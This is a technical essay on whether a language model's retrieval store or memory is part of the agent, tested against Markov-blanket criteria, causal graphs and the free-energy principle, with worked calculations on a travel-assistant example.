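# Markov blankets and causal agent discovery applied to a language model with a retrieval store

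## What is the system, and what would count as settling where its store belongs?

A language model with a retrieval store is an AI system with two main parts, a neural network that produces text and a store of text or records. A search program fetches passages from the store and adds them to the network's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation when the store is a fixed reference collection. They more often call it agent memory when the system also writes new records, so that it can retrieve a detail from today's conversation next week. In this literature, an agent is a system that selects actions to pursue a goal.

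Researchers disagree about whether the store is part of such an agent or part of its surroundings. In a philosophical precedent, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook of Otto, a man with failing memory, is part of his mind. The question also matters in practice, for example when deciding exactly what a safety test covered if the store changes afterwards. Two families of formal criteria seem able to answer it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates what lies inside it from what lies outside. Causal agent discovery, a method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, searches a causal graph for variables that behave like an agent's decisions. Both first require an exact description of the system.

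### One turn, step by step

A language model by itself keeps no record of what it has done. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes it as a stateless function that takes a prompt x and yields a probability distribution p(y | x) over continuations y, and "every inference call begins from scratch". The model has only its weights, which were fixed in training, and the text in its context window, the input it can take in at once. Roitman's example is a window of 128,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters), while a book of 500,000 words runs to about 670,000 tokens. Developers usually address these limits by adding a store.

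Suppose a user of a travel assistant writes, "Which train should I take on Thursday?" A program turns the message into a search query. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design. An embedding model has already converted every record in the store into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It converts the query too, and the program looks up the few records whose vectors are closest to the query's.

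Say the search returns a note that the user dislikes changing trains. The program pastes the note into the prompt next to the message, and the model recommends the direct train. Afterwards the system may write something back to the store, for instance that the user is going to Leeds. Writing usually does more than add a line. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a well-designed write step also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, and one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps.

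After the model answers, its weights remain unchanged, and the store remains too, though it may have a new record. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on its way from prompt to answer. Systems typically discard them at the end of a request, as Huang and colleagues explain, although some architectures cache part of them. So if a conversation on Monday affects an answer on Thursday, it normally does so through the store or the outside world, for example because the application sent the old transcript again.

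### The running example

The table fixes a simplified version of this system, with one set of variables for each turn t.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sₜ | The world: the user, the user's plans, any transcript the application keeps | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁ |
| Iₜ | The input that reaches the system | Sₜ |
| Qₜ | The search query | Iₜ |
| Mₜ | The store | Mₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁ |
| Rₜ | The retrieved passage | Qₜ, Mₜ |
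| Hₜ | The model's activations | Iₜ, Rₜ |
| Aₜ | The output, including any text the model sends to the store | Hₜ |
| Eₜ | Edits that other people or programs make to the store | None in the graph |

This set of variables is not from a published source, but it stays close to the equations in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. In those equations, the action depends on the input, the agent's goals and what a read function extracts from memory, and the next memory depends on the old memory, the input, the action and the feedback. The example drops goals and rewards and adds E. Another modeller could make some choices differently. Colleagues who edit a store are part of the world, so a fuller graph might have an arrow from S to E, and in many systems the model itself composes the query. The store has its own letter, separate from S, for convenience, and this does not settle where it belongs.

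Three variants differ only in what can change the store. Nothing can change a read-only corpus, so Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ. Roitman describes a glucose-monitoring assistant of this sort, whose fifteen guideline entries stay fixed while the model runs. Only the model can write to a private store, so the arrow from E disappears. A shared store keeps every arrow. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) study software projects of this kind, where coding agents read rule files, records of their own earlier work and outside documentation, all held as ordinary files in a project directory or in shared locations.

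### Graphs, independence and interventions

Read as a drawing, the table is a causal graph: a point for each variable, and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The drawing contains no closed loop, even though the output affects the store and the store affects the output, because the store that receives the output belongs to the next turn. The graph also says how to build up the probability of a whole turn from small pieces, one for each variable given its direct causes. Leaving off the subscript for turn t:

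P(I, Q, R, H, A, Mₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁ | S, M, E) = P(I | S) · P(Q | I) · P(R | Q, M) · P(H | I, R) · P(A | H) · P(Mₜ₊₁ | M, A, E) · P(Sₜ₊₁ | S, A)

*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) represents agents and their environments with graphs of the same general kind. It relies on the standard result that a distribution has all the independences the graph implies exactly when it factorises according to the graph.

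The independences in question are mostly conditional. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when someone who already knows Z learns nothing about X from learning Y. In the travel assistant, knowing the contents of the store helps predict the activations before anyone knows which passage the search returned, since a store full of complaints about missed connections makes it likely that the search will return one. But someone who knows the user's message and the retrieved passage learns nothing more about the activations from the other ten thousand records. In symbols, P(H | I, R, M) = P(H | I, R).

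Independence alone is not enough to determine what causes what. Suppose Monday's answer suggested a trip to Leeds, the system stored the suggestion, and on Tuesday the user asks about Leeds. Across many users, stores that mention Leeds will be correlated with messages that mention Leeds, but Monday's answer caused both, and neither caused the other. We can test whether the store M affects the user's message I by intervening on M. This means setting its value from outside, written do(M = m), which cuts the arrows into M and keeps the arrows out of it. If an engineer inserts a note about Leeds overnight, the user's next message stays as it would have been, so P(I | do(M = m)) = P(I), although P(I | M = m) generally differs from P(I). The retrieved passage, the activations and the answer may all change.

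Zhang and colleagues in effect intervened on R. They gave coding agents tasks that use the software library Torch and varied only the documentation. The agents passed 75.6% of the tasks with documentation for the correct version, 71.1% with none, and 37.8% with documentation for other versions. So what the model receives from the store affects what it does. This doesn't settle whether the store is part of the agent, because the user's message also affects what the model does, and hardly anyone counts the user as part of the agent.

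### Where current definitions put the store

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, treat an agent as a decision-making entity with parameters θ, and define its memory as "an externalized repository" that bridges the frozen knowledge in θ and a changing environment. At each step the agent observes o, retrieves m = Retrieve(M, o), and draws its action from a policy that depends on the standing instructions, o and m. Information flows in almost the same way in Roitman's equations, where the agent retrieves from M based on the observation, acts on the result, and writes the experience back. But Roitman defines the agent as the tuple (π, M, R, W), which consists of the policy, memory store, retrieval function and write function. Removing M would therefore leave Roitman's agent incomplete, while Luo and colleagues would still count the entity with parameters θ as an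 agent, only without its repository.

A more careful account of the data flow will not decide between the two formalisms, because both could describe the same running program and they differ in where they draw the system's boundary.

Other recent texts disagree about whether memory is part of the agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes memory in the tuple that characterises an agent, alongside goals and a generator of policies, and treats the foundation model separately, as the provider of reasoning. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the agent an "internal memory space". Zhang and colleagues instead describe memory as persistent state that agents read from their environment. Some of this disagreement is only about wording. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) places memory "outside the model", but that memory could still be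 inside a larger agent of which the model is one component.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, contrast the external database of retrieval-augmented generation with agent memory, which they call internal. Yet they also list modifying a shared memory buffer among the actions by which an agent manipulates its external environment. The two statements could be reconciled if sharing is what puts a store outside the agent. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early and influential treatment, comes close to this view. It proposes drawing the boundary by controllability and coupling. Wikipedia is external because other users may change it unexpectedly, while an offline copy that only the agent may write to counts as internal memory. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives another version of the idea, in which the environment is whatever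 the agent cannot modify. The two versions agree about a private store but conflict about a shared one, which is external under the first because others can modify it and internal under the second because the model can too.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes a further criterion, based partly on speed. It treats a store that takes 100 milliseconds to answer over a network as a tool the agent consults. A store that answers within 100 microseconds is eligible to be part of the agent's mind, and becomes part of it if the system's loop actually consults it. The running example has no variable for delay, so a faster disk would not change any arrows in its graph, and a criterion based only on the graph cannot distinguish the two stores.

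Even if the store serves as memory, it may still lie outside the agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an agent as externalising memory when it would need more internal capacity to perform as well without certain traces in its environment. They trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid, with or without a visible shortest path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the path collected more reward than one with 64 weights that could not. The path served partly as memory, though it was part of the environment by construction.

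### Four answers and three conditions

The store could be inside the agent, as the weights are on most accounts, or outside it, like a library the agent visits. It could also be part of the boundary through which the agent and the world affect each other. Or there could be no fact of the matter, in which case people draw the line wherever it suits their work. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* also allows for this last view, since it lets practitioners choose their own framing provided it is consistent and useful.

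To settle the question, a formal criterion should give a determinate verdict, which here means meeting three demanding conditions. The test of controllability and coupling is a convenient illustration of what each condition rules out, though its proponents offered it as practical guidance.

A criterion settles where the store belongs only if it picks out exactly one boundary. If it allows several, someone still has to choose between them on other grounds. For example, suppose engineers built a shared store for one particular model, and the store would be useless without that model. Coupling favours putting the store inside the system, controllability favours putting it outside, and there is no rule for weighing the two.

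The verdict must also stay the same under any equally accurate description of the system. Before applying any criterion, a modeller chooses a frame: the variables, the level of detail and the time scale. If the verdict differs between two equally accurate frames, it reflects the frame. Suppose the model shares a store with other writers, and each can edit only their own records. If we treat the store as one variable, it is external because others can change it. But if we split it into two variables, the model's records and everyone else's, the model's records become internal.

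Finally, the criterion must not presuppose the boundary it is meant to find, or its result will only repeat the modeller's assumption. For example, the test "only the agent may write to it" works only if we already know what the agent is. Suppose a separate program, itself a call to a language model, tidies the store every night. The store passes the test and counts as internal if that program is part of the agent, but fails and counts as external if it isn't.

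## What is a Markov blanket in a causal graph, and where does it fall around the model?

To predict one variable in a large graph, we usually need only a few of the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 to describe such a sufficient group. A set B is a Markov blanket of a variable X if X is not in B and, once we know the values in B, nothing else in the graph tells us anything more about X:

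P(X | B, all other variables) = P(X | B)

The definition also applies to a group of variables, the interior, in place of X. If the interior is an agent, the blanket looks like a promising candidate for the agent's boundary, because it accounts for all the statistical dependence between the agent and the variables beyond the blanket.

### Parents, children and the children's other parents

In a causal graph, a variable's direct causes are its parents and its direct effects are its children. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) gives a rule for finding a Markov blanket without calculating probabilities: the variable's parents, its children, and the children's other parents form a blanket.

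*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause movement, which sets off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of the movement consists of the burglar and the cat (its parents), the alarm (its child) and the power surge (the alarm's other parent). The blanket of John's call consists of only the alarm and the tinnitus.

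The first blanket has to include the power surge because it includes the alarm. Surges and movement are unrelated, so if we don't know whether the alarm went off, learning of a surge doesn't change how likely movement is. But if we know the alarm is ringing, a surge would explain it, and movement becomes less likely. Including the alarm in the blanket creates this dependence between movement and surges, and including the surge removes it.

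The rule follows from a general test called d-separation. Two variables are independent given a set Z if Z blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it if the variable is in Z. But if both of the path's arrows point into the variable, as they do at the alarm, it blocks the path unless Z includes that variable or anything it affects.

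### Blankets and minimal blankets

Adding Gloria's call to the blanket of the movement gives another blanket. Wang and Wang (2017) note in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* that any larger set containing a blanket is also a blanket. The definition alone is therefore too permissive for locating a boundary, because we could add almost any variable to a blanket. A minimal blanket is one from which we cannot remove any variable without losing the independence. Pearl calls this a Markov boundary, but many later authors call it the Markov blanket.

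The graphical rule always gives a blanket, but Pearl and colleagues warn that it may not be minimal. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, state that the rule gives the only minimal blanket when the probabilities contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, a condition called faithfulness. The calculations below assume faithfulness at first and then drop that assumption.

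### The model in a single turn

No published source applies the rule to the running example, so the following blankets are new calculations from the table of direct causes. Start with the model's activations H in one turn:

- The parents of H are the input I and the retrieved passage R.
- The only child of H is the output A.
- A has no other parents.

The blanket is therefore {I, R, A}. I and R are needed because they directly cause the activations, and A is needed because what the model wrote is evidence of what it computed. The store M affects the activations only through the passage, so on this calculation it lies outside the blanket, as do the user and the user's plans.

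The store has a much larger Markov blanket. Its parents are the previous turn's store, output and outside edits. Its children are the passage and the next turn's store, and the other parents of those children are the query, the current output and the current outside edits. These eight variables do not include the activations.

### Leaving out the retrieved passage

A modeller with no interest in how the search works might leave out Q and R. The activations then depend directly on the input and the store, with probabilities that we get by summing over every possible query and passage:

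P(H | I, M) = Σ P(Q | I) · P(R | Q, M) · P(H | I, R)

Now the parents of H are I and M, its child is still A, and the blanket is {I, M, A}. The store was outside the blanket and is now part of it, although nobody has changed the system.

Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, prove a general result that covers this step. If we keep only some of the variables in a graph, the kept variables contain exactly one smallest set that screens off the target in every distribution that fits the graph. A kept variable belongs to this set if some path still connects that variable to the target when we know all the other kept variables. Here the path from M through R to H stays open because R is no longer available to block it.

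The smaller model has less detail, but it gives exactly the same probabilities as the larger one for every variable they share. Reading the boundary off the most detailed model available would not settle where it falls, because adding detail moves it again. If we add a variable X for the assembled prompt, with I and R as its parents, then X becomes the only parent of H. The blanket shrinks to {X, A}, and the passage is now outside too. We could continue by adding the prompt's numerical encoding, and so on.

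Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar point about the alarm. A modeller could add the batteries in the neighbours' phones, and whether that is worth doing depends on the question. This flexibility is harmless for predicting burglaries. But the blanket of H also changes with how the system is described, so it can't give a definite verdict on the store.

### Exact functions and rival blankets

So far, each graph has had one minimal blanket for H. H can have more than one when some variables are exact functions of others, which is common in software. For example, many search programs always return the same passage for the same query and store.

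Suppose the user's message is fixed and we ignore the output. The store contains one note, which records that the user prefers either direct trains or cheap ones, with equal probability. The search always returns the note, so R = M. The activations favour the direct train with probability 0.9 if the note records a preference for direct trains, and 0.2 if it records a preference for cheap ones. If neither R nor M is known, the probability is 0.55. Given R, it is 0.9 or 0.2, and learning M as well doesn't change it. The same is true with R and M swapped, so {R} and {M} are both minimal blankets.

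The same thing happens in the full graph if a fixed procedure turns the message into a query and the search is deterministic. I and M then determine R, so {I, M, A} screens off the activations just as well as {I, R, A} does. The same interior therefore has two minimal blankets, one that includes the store and one that doesn't. Likewise, if the state of the world S determines the user's message exactly, S can replace I in a minimal blanket of the model.

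Liu and Liu call two such variables information equivalent, because each makes the other redundant for predicting the target. They prove that a target can have more than one minimal blanket only if there is information equivalence. According to Pearl and colleagues, the minimal blanket is guaranteed to be unique if every combination of values has positive probability. The train example violates this condition, since the search never returns the note about cheap trains when the store contains the note about direct ones.

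Determinism can also make a blanket smaller. If H covers only the activations from reading the prompt, I and R determine H completely, so A drops out of the blanket. If H also covers the writing of the answer, A normally stays, because the system usually picks each word partly at random and feeds it back into the network.

Researchers disagree about how often rival blankets occur. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, consider them common in practical data. Much of the interest comes from genetics, where different sets of genes can predict a disease about equally well. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) argues that they should be vanishingly rare apart from trivial cases, because each variable normally carries some information about the target that the others lack.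 That assumption is plausible for measurements of natural systems, but it does not apply to a deterministic search, where the passage carries no information beyond that in the message and the store.

Wang and Wang prove that if we add slight noise to every variable outside any one of the rival blankets, that blanket becomes the only minimal one. Which blanket is minimal therefore depends on where the noise is. If the search breaks ties between equally good records at random, R contains information that I and M do not determine, so every blanket of H must include R. If the search is exact but the logs garble some of the passages, an analyst working from the logs will find that {I, M, A} is the better blanket. It would be strange for an agent's boundary to depend on the quality of the logs.

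An intervention can separate R from M more cleanly. If an engineer pastes a different passage into the prompt and leaves the store unchanged, the activations change with the passage. This shows that R is the direct cause and that M acts through it, which observed data could not reveal while R and M varied together. But this is a reason to draw the agent's boundary at the direct causes of H only if we have already decided that H is the agent.

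### Choosing what goes inside

An agent that remembers last week's conversation exists for more than one turn, so we should also group each kind of variable over all turns. We extend the rule to the whole interior by collecting the parents, children and children's other parents of its variables, then removing any that are in the interior. The resulting blanket includes the values of its variables at every turn.

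If only the activations are inside, the blanket is again {I, R, A}. Now put the query, the store and the passage inside as well, and go through their direct causes:

- The query depends on I.
- The store depends on its own earlier contents, which are inside, and on A and E.
- The passage depends only on the query and the store, which are both inside.
- The activations depend on I and on the passage, which is inside.

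The only child outside the interior is A, whose only parent is H. So the blanket of the enlarged system is {I, A, E}, and only the world S lies beyond it. An intermediate choice includes the search program's query and result but not the store itself.

| What we put inside | Blanket | Where that leaves the store |
|---|---|---|
| H | I, R, A | Outside |
| Q, R, H | I, M, A | In the boundary |
| Q, M, R, H | I, A, E | Inside |

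All three are correct blankets in the same graph, with the same variables and probabilities. For a read-only or private store, the last blanket reduces to {I, A}, because nobody else's edits reach the store. Whether the store is private or shared, which mattered for the test of controllability, therefore affects which variables make up the blanket when we count the store as inside, but it gives no reason to count the store as inside or outside.

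Some interiors give unhelpful results. If we also count the output as inside, its effects on the world make S part of the blanket, which becomes {I, E, S} and leaves nothing outside it. We might reject that choice for that reason, but the three interiors in the table would still remain.

Blanket size alone does not settle which interior to choose, even if a real system should have few points of contact with its surroundings. For a shared store, all three options have blankets with three kinds of variable. Moving E inside along with the store reduces the blanket to {I, A}, but then other people's edits count as part of the agent. The count also depends on the frame, since adding the assembled prompt X reduces the blanket of H to two.

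If we instead take the world S as the interior, its blanket is {I, A}, and the model, the store and other people's edits all lie together on the other side of the blanket. The definition is symmetric, so it does not identify either side as the agent.

The eight kinds of variable in the running example allow 254 interiors, excluding the empty set and the whole graph, and the rule gives a blanket for each. We can therefore use it to find a system's boundary once we have said what the system contains, but the contents are what is in dispute. Luo and colleagues, who treat memory as an external repository, could put H inside and get a correct blanket. Roitman, whose agent includes its store and retrieval function, could put Q, M, R and H inside and get another correct blanket.

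## What does the free-energy principle add, and does its blanket place the store?

Pearl's rule finds a blanket for any interior, so we need another way to choose the interior. The free-energy principle might provide one because it puts more conditions on a blanket. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a theory of the brain and later extended it to all living things. According to the principle, we can describe any system that persists behind a Markov blanket as if it were inferring what lies on the other side. If only the model alone or only the model with its store met the conditions, we could use the principle to decide where the store belongs.

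### From a blanket to a belief

Friston starts from a physical system whose state x changes continuously:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The flow f(x) is the direction in which the system tends to move from state x, and ω is random noise. Each variable in x is internal, external or part of the blanket. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of a bacterium, whose internal states describe things like its cytoplasm and ribosomes and whose external states describe its environment. The blanket consists of sensory and active states. *Markov blankets in the brain* defines sensory states as those that affect internal states but are not affected by them, and active states as those that affect external states but are not affected by them. The blanket is a statistical boundary and need not coincide with a physical one such as a cell membrane.

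The construction also assumes a steady state. If we leave the system alone for long enough, the probability of finding it in any given state stops changing, wherever the system started. The state itself keeps moving, much as the temperature of a heated room keeps fluctuating around the thermostat's setting. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston applies the blanket condition to this steady-state distribution, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) presents the theory in the same form. Writing μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the sensory and active states together, the condition is:

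p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

This is a present-time blanket, because it conditions only on the boundary's current values.

The next step leads from the blanket to inference. Each blanket state b has a most likely internal state, and it also has a probability distribution over external states. If no two blanket states share the same most likely internal state, we can work out the distribution from the internal state alone. Friston interprets this as the internal state encoding a belief about what is outside. If q is the encoded belief, the free energy is:

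F = −log p(b) + D(q ‖ p(η | b))

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the boundary is in an improbable state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution. This divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise.

Suppose a quarter of the messages to the travel assistant are of one kind, and nine in ten people who send that kind want a direct train rather than a cheap one. Such a message has a surprise of −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. A belief that gives direct and cheap trains equal odds has a divergence of 0.74 bits from these odds, so F is 2 + 0.74 = 2.74 bits. Correcting the belief to 0.9 for a direct train lowers F to 2 bits, and only actions that lead to less surprising messages can lower it further. According to the principle, internal and active states move, on average, in the direction that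 reduces F.

Later versions replace states with paths, where a path is all of a variable's values over some period. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's path, which in effect makes it a whole-history blanket. The most likely internal path encodes a belief about the external path. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents a method for finding blankets in data, and also defines them on paths rather than on steady states.

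### Which systems qualify

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that Friston's papers define the blanket in two different ways. In a 2013 paper's definition, internal states do not directly affect sensory or external states, and external states do not directly affect active or internal states. Later papers define it by the steady-state independence given above.

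Neither definition implies the other. One counterexample has four variables: one internal, one external, one sensory and one active. Each variable tends to return to zero, every permitted influence has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden influences are absent. At steady state, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables. In another example, the internal and external variables affect each other directly but are independent given the blanket.

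Biehl and colleagues also found a gap in the step to inference. The 2013 argument's premise is that the divergence D doesn't change when the internal and active states change, and its conclusion is that D must be at its minimum of zero. They construct cases in which D is constant but as large as we like, so the encoded belief can be arbitrarily wrong.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). According to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), the reply adds a restriction on the system's flow and claims inference only on average. In the newer formulations, the belief now depends on the most likely internal state given the boundary, rather than the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version. But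 the most likely internal state is a function of the boundary's state, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the interior rather than the boundary. This matters for the store because the belief was supposed to make one side of the blanket an agent.

Aguilera and colleagues also examined how many systems meet the conditions. They took the simplest suitable class, linear systems with weak interactions, and gave them the right pattern of influences. They then calculated the dependence that remains between internal and external states when we know the blanket. Up to second order in the strength of the interactions, it is proportional to:

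(sensory → external) × (sensory → internal) + (active → external) × (active → internal)

If an active variable affects both sides of the boundary, its past values have influenced both, and those values can't be inferred from its present value. The sum is zero if no boundary variable affects both sides, and otherwise only if the strengths happen to cancel. The theory also requires the system and its environment to affect each other symmetrically, which Aguilera and colleagues consider highly unusual for living things.

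Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that the right pattern of influences doesn't guarantee a blanket, and derive conditions under which it does. They split the flow into a part that moves towards more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. If the steady state is Gaussian and no circulation links the four groups of variables, there is a blanket. They also argue that the terms that can prevent a blanket will almost always vanish in a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, but they leave open whether real systems are like this.

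Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, summarises a more general result by Dalton Sakthivadivel about weak blankets, which may leak a little. The result uses an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and tends to zero as sparsely connected systems get larger. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that essentially all physical systems have blankets, and that blankets are rare only in small systems.

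Friston also objected that linear systems are poor models of living ones. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) therefore tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. One was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in this pair after approximating its distribution as Gaussian. Without that approximation, ten million simulated trajectories showed that the two sides were still dependent given the boundary.

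The other was a network of six binary units. Its blanket was exact when the connections were symmetric but failed when they were asymmetric, and the failure tended to be larger the further the network was from equilibrium. Both systems have only six variables, so the results don't refute the claim about large systems.

Neither outcome of this debate clearly helps us locate a boundary. If blankets are rare, many boundaries that we have good reason to draw will fail the test. If nearly every large system has them, finding one around the model and its store is weak evidence that the boundary is in the right place.

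### Three positions for the store

No published source applies these definitions to the running example, so the following results are new. The example proceeds in turns instead of continuously, so "affects" here means "directly causes in the graph". The interiors are the three from the previous section.

| Internal | Sensory | Active | External | Present-time blanket | Whole-history blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
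| H | I, R | A | S, Q, M, E | Holds | Holds |
| Q, R, H | I, M | A | S, E | Holds | Holds |
| Q, M, R, H | I, E | A | S | Fails | Holds |

All three placements of the store fit the 2013 pattern of influences, so the 2013 definition does not distinguish between them. The present-time blanket condition seems to rule out placing the store inside, since that is the only placement for which it fails.

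If the store is outside the system, the Markov blanket condition holds because the input and the retrieved passage screen off the activations from everything external. But it holds trivially, as it would for a pocket calculator, whose circuits respond only to the keys pressed. The model meets the condition because no activations carry over from one turn to the next, which is little evidence of agency.

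The result also depends on treating the weights as constants. Training text reflects the world, so the weights are correlated with the world and would have been different if it had been different. If we add the weights to the graph as a variable, the activations depend on them as well as on the prompt, and the present-time blanket around the model alone fails too.

For a read-only store, as for the weights, the result of the test depends on the modeller's choice of variables. If we treat the store's contents as a constant, they can't be correlated with anything, so we can put the store inside without breaking the blanket. If we treat them as a variable that reflects the world, putting the store inside breaks the blanket.

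### A shared past worth 0.531 bits

When the model can write to the store, the present-time blanket fails because past events can affect both the store and the world. Suppose that on Monday the assistant recommends either the direct train or the cheap one, each with probability 0.5, and the system copies the recommendation exactly into the store. The user plans to take the recommended train with probability 0.9 and the other train with probability 0.1. On Tuesday the user asks about restaurants. Neither the message nor the answer contains anything about trains, and nobody edits the store.

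On Tuesday there are four possible combinations of note and plan:

| | User plans the direct train | User plans the cheap train |
|---|---|---|
| Note says direct | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Note says cheap | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the note and the plan were independent, each combination would have a probability of 0.25. The information they share is the average logarithm of the ratio between the actual probability and this one:

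2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.531 bits

The user's plan has 1 bit of uncertainty, and reading the note reduces it to 0.469 bits. Knowing the boundary's current values does not change this, because Tuesday's conversation is about restaurants. So the store, inside the boundary, and the world, outside it, are dependent given those values.

If we also condition on Monday's answer, the shared information falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Once we know that the assistant recommended the direct train, we already know what the note contains, so we learn nothing more about the plan by reading it.

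The size of the failure depends on what the user talks about. If a random half of Tuesday's messages state the plan outright and the rest don't mention it, the average falls to about 0.27 bits. It would be odd if a store came closer to being part of an agent whenever the user repeated something already in it.

The example shows the mismatch that Biehl and colleagues identified, since it has the right pattern of influences but lacks the independence. The independence fails because the output is an active variable that affects both the store inside and the user outside, which is the cause given in the formula from Aguilera and colleagues.

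The reply that large systems have blankets doesn't help much here. Suppose the store contains a thousand notes, each related to its own plan in the way just described. The store and the world then share 531 bits, so the total dependence grows with the store. But only a thousand of the million possible note-plan pairs are dependent, so a measure that averages over all pairs will be close to zero. Whether we say that the large system nearly has a blanket depends on which measure we use.

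It's also doubtful whether a store has the local structure that Heins and Da Costa describe. Given a suitable message, a similarity search can return any record, however old, so the records don't interact only with their neighbours.

### Memory behind a blanket

The present-time blanket creates the same problem for memories in the brain. *Causal blankets* (2020) points out that this blanket rules out any dependence that comes from past events and survives only in memory. An old memory is an example if no current sensation caused it and it isn't causing any current action. Someone who used the blanket to exclude the store from the agent would therefore also have to exclude much of human memory from the person.

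Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) try to resolve this in *Memory and Markov Blankets*. They treat the light-sensitive cells of the eye as a blanket between the brain and a visible surface. If everything the brain and the surface share had to pass through the current state of those cells, we would forget the surface as soon as we closed our eyes.

Their answer is that a system has a steady-state distribution but is never at it. The distribution describes what to expect once the system's starting point no longer affects it. Observing something gives the system a new starting point, and the independence need not hold until the effect of that one has also faded. Memory is then a temporary violation of the blanket, which in some cases may last for many years.

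One simulated system had one internal, one external and one blanket variable, and a steady state with an exact blanket. Fixing the blanket variable precisely, as if someone had just observed it, made the internal and external variables dependent. The dependence then died away, and it did so sooner when the noise in those two variables was stronger. A second system, with discrete categories instead of continuous values, also showed temporary dependence.

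This shows that a system whose steady state has a blanket can also have a memory, but not that systems with memories generally have such a steady state. The train example, repeated daily, has a steady state without a blanket. Suppose that each day the assistant makes a new random recommendation, a new note replaces the old one, and the user's plan for the next day follows the new recommendation with probability 0.9. The probabilities are the same every day, so this is a steady state. But the note and the plan share 0.531 bits every day, given the current boundary, which violates the blanket condition. The violation persists because each day's recommendation affects both the note and the plan.

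Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that such cases are normal. They see little reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given only the current sensory and motor states, and often see reason to expect dependence. But under mild assumptions, internal and external states are independent given the whole history of sensory and motor states.

The running example fits this account. The store's contents depend on its initial contents and on every output and edit since. If we know all of these, we learn nothing more about the world from the current contents. This requires that the initial contents had no connection with the world. If an engineer loaded this year's timetables before the first turn, the store and the world were already connected when the history began. We can restore the blanket by starting the history earlier and counting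 the loading as an edit.

The whole-history blanket therefore allows the store to be inside, but it also allows the other two positions. This is expected, because the blankets in the previous section also included their variables at every turn. A test that conditions only on the present would instead exclude ordinary memory.

The belief interpretation does not narrow the choice either. In the steady-state version, the belief comes from the most likely internal state given the current boundary. When the user asks about restaurants, the two possible notes are equally likely, so the belief can't depend on what the note actually says, and the odds on the user's plan stay even. In the path-based version, Monday's recommendation is part of the blanket's path and determines the note, so the belief that goes with a note about the direct train is 0.9. But the path gives that probability whether or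 not we look at the store, and it would give the same 0.9 with the store outside, because Monday's output is in the boundary in both cases.

### A store that only grows

The steady-state version has another problem if the system never deletes anything. Suppose it adds a record with probability 0.5 on each turn. On average, the store gains 50 records after 100 turns and 5,000 after 10,000 turns. The probability that the store is still below any given size tends to zero as the number of turns grows. The distribution over its contents therefore never settles, so there is no steady state.

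Treating the store as external does not solve this, because the steady state has to cover the external states too. Leaving the store out of the description and keeping only the passages it returns may not solve it either, because the distribution of those passages may keep changing as the store grows and offers more candidates for each query.

Parr and colleagues justify requiring a steady state by arguing that something would soon become unrecognisable if every disturbance changed it permanently. An append-only store is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Every write changes it permanently, but its users will easily recognise it as the same store next year.

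There are several ways to recover a steady state:

- **Deleting old records.** If the system keeps only the latest thousand records, the distribution can settle, provided that what it writes also follows a stable pattern.
- **Setting a limit without deleting.** The store eventually fills up and stops changing. But each run ends with different records and keeps them for ever, so the system never forgets its early history, as the theory requires.
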